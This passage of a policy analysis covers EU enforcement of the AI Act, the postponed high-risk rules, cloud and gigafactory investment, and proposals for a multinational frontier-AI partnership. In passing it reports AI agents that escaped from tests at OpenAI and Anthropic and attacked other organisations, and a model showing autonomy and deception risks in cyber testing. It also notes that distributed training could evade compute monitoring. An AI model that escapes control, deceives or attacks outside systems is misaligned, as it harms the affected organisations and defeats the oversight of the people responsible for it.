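The first major test of the new powers may concern the AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and attacked other organisations. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had attacked organisations based in the EU.

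The AI Act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases, because both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

If the lawyers who doubt the Commission's case are right, the EU can regulate a model once it is on sale but not the earlier experiments, which is the stage at which OpenAI's failure happened. A broad reading of the Act would cover those experiments, but it could also discourage ordinary research. OpenAI's test was meant to find out how dangerous its models were, and a company that fears a fine for a failed safety test might run fewer tests. The Commission could reduce this effect by investigating how well a company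 contained its models and not penalising it for what the test revealed.

### Which rules the EU postponed

While the Commission prepared to enforce one part of the Act, the EU postponed another. In June 2026 the Council of the EU, where national governments vote on laws, gave final approval to a package that delays the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from August 2028 if the system is part of a product such as a lift or a toy. The EU's official journal published the change on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)).

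In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cypriot minister who presented the package said it would make Europe more competitive. The package also limits the Act where other safety laws already contain similar requirements, so a medical device manufacturer, for instance, may not have to prove the same thing twice. Removing duplicate paperwork can save money without making anyone less safe. But the delay means that, for at least 16 months, people who apply for jobs through AI systems will go without protections the EU had promised them.

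As well as loosening rules, the package bans AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, from December 2026. The Commission had been investigating the social network X since January over such images from its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The EU thus relaxed rules that affect many European businesses but kept its powers over general-purpose models, most of which come from abroad. American companies could fairly suspect protectionism, although those powers also cover European developers such as Mistral, and the Commission had linked the delay to unfinished technical standards. Frontier models had also become more dangerous by the summer of 2026, which is a good reason to supervise them first.

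### Paying for European computing

Rules alone can't guarantee that a foreign service keeps running, so the Commission also wants more infrastructure in Europe. When it presented its technology sovereignty package in June 2026, von der Leyen said that Europe must not depend on others for the technologies that keep hospitals and energy grids working (European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026)). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch" (Brussels Signal's *EU moves to lock US tech giants out of sensitive cloud market* (2026)). Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market.

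The Commission proposes four levels of sovereignty for cloud services that hold public-sector data. Blancato describes them as follows:

| Level | Main condition | Whether American companies could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | Yes |
| 2 | More distance between the data and the United States | Yes, through clouds that a European partner mostly owns |
| 3 | Stricter limits on foreign interference | Only if the Commission grants an exception |
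| 4 | Full EU control | No |

Only about 1 per cent of public-sector data would need the fourth level. The Commission also left a general duty to "buy European" out of its proposal because it feared American retaliation, which shows the limits of von der Leyen's promise that Europe sets its own regulations. France wants such a preference, while Germany favours a more open approach. National governments would enforce the levels, so American companies might look for contracts in the more lenient countries.

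The package's €422 billion consists of €200 billion for data centres, €120 billion for chips, €100 billion for cloud services and AI, and €2 billion for open-source software. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that most of these figures are targets for money the Commission hopes to attract.

The EU's planned AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for which it invited bids in July, are more concrete. Each must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's strongest existing AI centres. Public bodies will buy computing time in advance, which reduces the risk for private investors. Most of the public money will come from the EU budget that starts in 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

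Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but the organisers have extended the deadline for one part of the tender to 4 February 2027 so that national governments can finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). The winners are supposed to start operating within 18 months of their selection, so some gigafactories may not open until the second half of 2028, when training a frontier model will probably cost far more than it does now.

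The gigafactories will probably also depend on American hardware. Following a trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for them (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*). The gigafactories would protect Europe if an American cloud company withdrew its services, but not if the US government stopped the sale of chips.

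### What each government gives up

China accepts less computing power to rely on its own chips, though American export controls leave it little choice. Alvin Wang Graylin, in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), describes the shortage as manageable but says that Chinese laboratories also lose engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips. Control within China can also waste computing capacity. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant, writes in DigiChina's forum that state companies and agencies have long preferred to have their own computers, which spreads scarce processors across small, inefficient data centres. The new plan pushes these organisations to share computing resources.

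Beijing has so far given up some control over open-weight models to gain influence. In his 2026 work report to the legislature, Premier Li Qiang praised Chinese models for leading the world in open-source AI. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* explains that publishing model weights wins goodwill, attracts investors and suits companies that lack the chips to serve every user themselves.

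Chinese officials began to reconsider this exchange in July 2026. They discussed requiring licences to export advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, and considered treating the theft or leak of model technology as a national security offence (RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026)). The Jamestown Foundation expected the rules to vary with a model's level of risk (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*). When draft export rules appeared in October, Concordia AI concluded that they would not end open-weight releases. Beijing seems willing to withhold the most dangerous capabilities, but not to give up the influence it gains from open models.

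The United States has given up some foreign trust to decide who may use its models. After the June order, Japan's Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", Lawfare reports. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate". Both companies had something to sell, so their statements show that they saw a market for independence but don't show that many customers had left. The administration also gave up some safety when it asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, though it later reversed the request.

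The EU has postponed some protections to help its companies and accepted American suppliers to avoid a trade conflict. It has not yet had to choose between safety and access to frontier models, but the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could force it to, because the Commission's strongest measure is to take a model off the market. European hospitals and firms would then lose the model, as they lost Fable 5 in June, but this time because of a European decision.

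A developer that knows how much Europe needs its model may doubt that the Commission would ever recall it. Fines avoid this problem, but a company might accept even a large fine if changing its model would cost more. The threat of a recall would be more believable if European users had an adequate substitute ready. A reserve model would therefore help the Commission enforce its safety rules, as well as protect Europe from a foreign supplier.

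## Whether several countries could secure all three goals by building together

A reserve model protects a country only if it can replace the foreign model, and no middle power can afford to keep building such models alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that several middle powers run a frontier developer together. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A month before the Blueprint appeared, Bengio said Canada was too small to have influence alone, but it would be a "huge mistake" to think it was too late to catch up (Hemmadi, 2025, *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone*).

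### Four ways to get frontier AI

Abecassis and colleagues start from the choice between depending on foreign AI and growing weaker without it. They compare four strategies:

| Strategy | Capability | Sovereign control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | Weak, because the supplier can refuse service or change the licence | Low at first, but the dependence lasts |
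| Adopt open-weight models | More than six months behind, and the gap could grow | Less dependence on foreigners, but still some | Low |
| Back national champions | Behind, because each country works separately | Partial, and the companies may need foreign owners | High for each country, with duplicated infrastructure |
| Form a partnership | At the frontier, if members pool resources and choose their research well | Strong, through joint decisions and guaranteed access | Shared |

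The comparison makes the partnership look better than it should, because the last row describes a plan while the first three describe what countries already do. The strong rating for control also rests on the assumption, acknowledged in the memo's notes, that members can keep buying American chips.

Open-weight models are the cheapest alternative to the plan. Abecassis and colleagues argue that licences may forbid military use, and that governments may stop companies from publishing models once they become dangerous enough. They also expect the leaders to reinvest their profits and pull further ahead. Events since then have given this argument mixed support. Chinese officials considered licences for exporting open-weight models, but the lag in cyber skills had shrunk to four to seven months by July 2026.

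### What the members would pool

The economic case for building together is that countries can share the cost of training a model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short summary of the proposal, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so ten countries that train one together can each pay a tenth. Each country then runs the model as much as its own users need.

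Abecassis and colleagues project these costs for the most expensive projects, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| One computing cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These figures are based on the assumption that the cost of a training run grows 2.4-fold each year. If it grew 3.5-fold, the rate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a run in 2028 would cost about $20 billion, three times as much. They also leave out salaries, and a leading developer may carry out several such projects a year.

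The computing power in the memo's plan would come from machines that Europe already has or intends to build. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 processors, and five gigafactories with at least 100,000 each were expected by 2027, according to the memo. Some of these may now open only in the second half of 2028. The Commission estimates that each needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion (Open Future, 2026, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*). When bidding opened in July, the €30 billion programme had firm commitments of only about €1 billion (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*).

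Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either work outside the United States and China or come from a country other than those two. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts people a partnership might recruit, including some who moved to California long ago. Many would want evidence that the project was serious before they gave up shares in an American company.

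Data would be easier to share. Most of a frontier model's training data is public, but developers pay experts a great deal to write and label examples. Members could pay for this work once and add data from their own governments and industries.

### Reliability as a selling point

Abecassis and colleagues also see an unmet need for reliable AI, because valuable industries want control over their AI tools and confidence in them before using them widely. They argue that countries with strong courts and data protection are well placed to meet this demand. If so, safety work would help the partnership find customers.

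But American developers have the same reason to make their models reliable, and more engineers to do it. The partnership's advantage would be a model that the US government can't withdraw. Armies and power companies may pay extra for that, but a furniture maker probably won't.

### Why a buyer might want to be an owner

The comparison of strategies has no column for safety. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, August 2026) adds the missing argument about safety. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, also worked on the Blueprint.

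That June, Europe lost access to Mythos 5, and getting the model back solved the problem. The essay contrasts this with an event in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test, which better access to them would not have prevented. Buyers receive a finished model and have no say in what its training rewards, who oversees it or how fast the developer proceeds. Joint owners could, for example, tell their engineers to reward honesty or to stop a training run that was teaching a model to cheat.

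Europe spent June asking for access to Mythos 5. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that the model behaved alarmingly during cyber testing in July. Britain's AI Security Institute said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

The essay concedes that joint ownership does not make a partnership "safety-leaning by default". Joint ownership only lets the members choose not to race, and they might still race.

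Ownership would also give members a say only over the model they built together. If an American company's agent escaped and attacked a Swedish hospital, Sweden's seat on the partnership's board would be little help. The partnership would protect the hospital mainly by replacing riskier models the hospital uses or by giving its defenders better tools.

Countries can also gain some influence without owning a developer. The EU can require changes to models sold in Europe. On 9 November 2026, nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Canada and Japan, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) with nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation where appropriate. These promises cover stages at which Hatz and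 Andersson Lipcsey say buyers have no influence, but "where appropriate" leaves the companies plenty of discretion over evaluation, whereas an owner could insist on it.

### One training run in several countries

A partnership would start with far fewer chips than its rivals. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for RAND, measures capacity in Nvidia H100 equivalents. At the beginning of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 and the United States roughly 1.4 million. If all confirmed and likely plans succeed, Europe will have 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. Europe's capacity would rise from about one eleventh of the American total to at most one sixth, but the gap would grow from 1.3 million to more than 16 million.

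In September 2026 a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed that Europe aim for 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*). On the RAND figures, Europe would have about 14 per cent of the combined European and American capacity, and less if China is included.

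Europe's chips are also spread across many clusters, each too small for frontier training. In an ordinary training run, the chips share their results after every step, which requires extremely fast connections within one site. Distributed training lets distant sites work together over slower connections. Each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 100 steps, then the sites combine their changes and continue.

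Suppose the changes to a model take up 200 gigabytes and each training step lasts ten seconds. Sending them to another site after every step would need a connection of 160 gigabits per second, but sending them every 100 steps would need only 1.6 gigabits per second. Douillard (2026) describes a newer version from Google DeepMind in which the sites exchange data without waiting for one another, so a fault at one site doesn't halt the rest.

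Andersson Lipcsey and Negele find that distributed training would ease two of Europe's problems. Electricity companies are usually more willing to supply several smaller sites than one that needs several gigawatts. More countries could also host part of the project, which makes political agreement easier. But they acknowledge that the method adds no chips, and this admission carries some weight because both support a partnership and Negele co-wrote the Blueprint.

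Nobody has yet shown that the newest versions work for the largest frontier models. A European team described by Ciccone (2025) planned to train a 14-billion-parameter model across at least three public computing centres, but Kimi K3 has 200 times as many parameters.

Results from training on volunteers' computers, which look even less promising, are a poor guide to what a partnership could do. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the largest models trained this way used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such projects, which have no central coordinator, from centrally coordinated training across data centres. A partnership would have a coordinator and could pay for fast connections.

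The volunteers' projects do matter for safety. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that training over the internet will stay far behind the frontier. A partnership would use the same techniques as the volunteers, so improving them might also help people train powerful models without a large data centre that inspectors could find.

### The price of the frontier

Abecassis and colleagues do not plan to match American spending. They want the partnership to bet on new algorithms and on more trustworthy models, and they point out that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier on smaller budgets. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, considers such bets long shots. If a much better method exists, a company with more computing power and talent will probably find it first. He therefore prices a project that copies what the leading American developers do. His total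 is about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying teams and technology from existing AI companies | 25 |
| Public supercomputers and rented machines until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
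| Foreign AI agents to help with the research | 3 |

Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centres might be "off by a lot" and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. He is referring to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are considerably faster than H100s, so one project would need more computing power than all of Europe is on course to have in 2030.

The payments include cheaper electricity for households and industry, and money for regions that host data centres. Leicht calls them "effectively a package of bribes", although he thinks some are defensible as ordinary public investment. The staff bill is high because the project would have no publicly traded shares to offer, so it would have to pay researchers in cash what American companies pay in stock.

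The project would also depend on its rivals at first, because AI agents already do much of the work at leading developers and a newcomer has none of its own. Leicht suggests buying agents from American companies before the US government notices that the project might succeed. If everything went well, the project could have a frontier model about two years after launch.

Abecassis and colleagues say in the Blueprint that even a project that missed the frontier would be worthwhile, because it would bring home talent and build useful datasets. Leicht disagrees, saying that importing is cheaper as long as Washington keeps selling its best models, so a country needs its own developer only if Washington withholds them. In that case, he argues, a second-best model would be little consolation.

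This leaves out short interruptions like the one in June, when a second-best model would have been an adequate backup. The need for a backup could justify a much smaller project, though not one costing $500 billion. Leicht himself favours encouraging second-best models where ordinary economic policy can do it.

### Keeping the members together

Members would have to agree on who pays, where to put the laboratory and who runs it. Leicht wants a small group of founders to run it like a private company, with a senior official from each country handling relations with its government. Abecassis and colleagues suggest a few core sites, benefits in proportion to contributions, and managers who can act without every member's agreement.

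Washington could break up the group by making one member a better offer. Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely founders. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, partly because they need American security guarantees. Britain might join and then leave if Washington offered it large data centres and an exemption from export controls.

If a member values success at 100 and gives the project a 30 per cent chance, it should accept any American offer worth more than 30. Each departure lowers the chance of success for those who remain, so the next member will settle for less. A penalty for leaving would help, and Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money in advance and lose their shares if they withdraw.

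The United States already offers other countries its own international AI consortium, Pax Silica. It announced an expansion of the consortium in late June 2026, while foreigners were still cut off from Fable 5 (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*).

The US could also refuse to sell the chips. Renting American computers would not solve this, because the US is also assembling legal powers to restrict remote access, according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026). Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" in response, in which members would threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that Nvidia's suppliers need. He expects Nvidia to lobby for the project, to protect its own business. The threat is risky, because members would use up bargaining power that could otherwise secure access to American models.

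### CERN and Airbus

Supporters often mention CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose members contribute in proportion to their means and together lead a field that none could lead alone. But a frontier AI developer relies on trade secrets, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, whereas physicists publish their results. Delay also matters more in AI, because a model that comes a year late has lost most of its value, while a late discovery at CERN is just as true.

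Airbus is a closer match because it had a powerful American competitor. Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* describes how European governments pooled money and talent in the 1970s to challenge Boeing. However, airlines use an aircraft for decades, so Airbus could enter the market late and still find buyers. Boeing also couldn't use its existing aircraft to design the next one faster, as AI developers do with their best models. Abecassis and colleagues accept that any such precedent would need major changes to work at the pace of AI development.

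Taylor and Tan want an "Airbus for AI" that would train basic models and give them away. Companies such as Mistral and Cohere could then move up to 70 per cent of their budget for basic training to more specialised work. Giving the models away would spread capability widely, including to attackers if the models were near the frontier. The Blueprint leaves the founders to decide whether to publish the models, license them or run them centrally.

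Countries already share the work of running AI models, which is easier than building them. Computing centres and cloud companies in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia have pooled machines to offer Apertus, an open model the Swiss had already built, to users around the world.

### One more competitor

A partnership that reached the frontier would add another developer, which makes disaster more likely in most models of AI competition. If three developers each have a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, adding a fourth with a 1 per cent chance raises the combined risk from 5.9 to 6.8 per cent. To bring the combined risk below its original level, the fourth would have to lead each of the others to cut its own risk from 2 to below 1.7 per cent.

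Abecassis and colleagues give some reasons to think a partnership of several countries could secure all three goals. The partnership would not have to chase short-term profits, and researchers who dislike secretive companies might prefer to work for it. Its rivals would then have to become more responsible to keep their staff. Members would also have more influence in negotiations over international rules, because they could offer to slow down their own frontier developer, which countries that only buy AI can't do.

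These benefits are possible but speculative. A government that had spent its share of $500 billion would be under pressure to show results, and political leaders already describe AI development as a race. "We can win this race and we want to win this race," President Macron said at a Paris summit in December 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The project would also put more pressure on others to hurry as it approached the frontier, while a project far behind would have little influence.

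Middle powers can work on safety without competing to build frontier models. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals offering about $10 million, suggests that they act as independent evaluators or as neutral inspectors of an agreement between the great powers. A country that builds its own frontier models might find it harder to be accepted as neutral.

### A vote in place of national control

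Each member would also give up some control over the model to the others. If ten countries decide by majority, Canada may have to accept the release of a model that it considers dangerous. If all ten must agree, Canada can block the release, but every other member can block proposals too. If each member independently had a 10 per cent chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only 35 per cent of the time, and the delays would make it very hard for the project to keep up with the frontier.

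A country that now has no vote on American models would still be better off with one vote in ten. Abecassis and colleagues add that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold a model from everyone else, which a single state can do on its own. This difficulty makes access more dependable, but it could also make a dangerous model harder to withhold.

Members could keep more control if each held a copy of the weights, because no partner could then switch the model off. But a partnership of ten would have ten sites to protect from theft. It could guard the weights better at one or two sites, but the host countries could cut off the other members.

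### What governments had committed by December 2026

On 2 December 2026, seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the closest thing so far to a joint developer. The countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory that will practise open science and look "beyond Large Language Models". The laboratory will start with more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners, among them the American chip company AMD.

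Member countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year. That equals about 11,400 processors running continuously, less than half as many as Jupiter has. Leicht's project would have 3 million processors. EFAI is therefore a small version of the Blueprint's bet on new methods. It could produce a breakthrough, but it lacks the means to train models as large as the leaders'.

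EFAI should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Two days before the launch, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026)).

Other European money is going mainly to industry. Nineteen EU countries plan to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI (Krempl, 2026, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*). At the December summit, eight large companies also promised joint projects, including computing centres from Mistral and the chip-machine maker ASML.

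Governments outside the EU have agreed more readily on testing AI than on building it together. Canada, Japan and Britain signed the Paris Declaration, but none was among EFAI's founders. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still urged Britain to help bring middle powers together.
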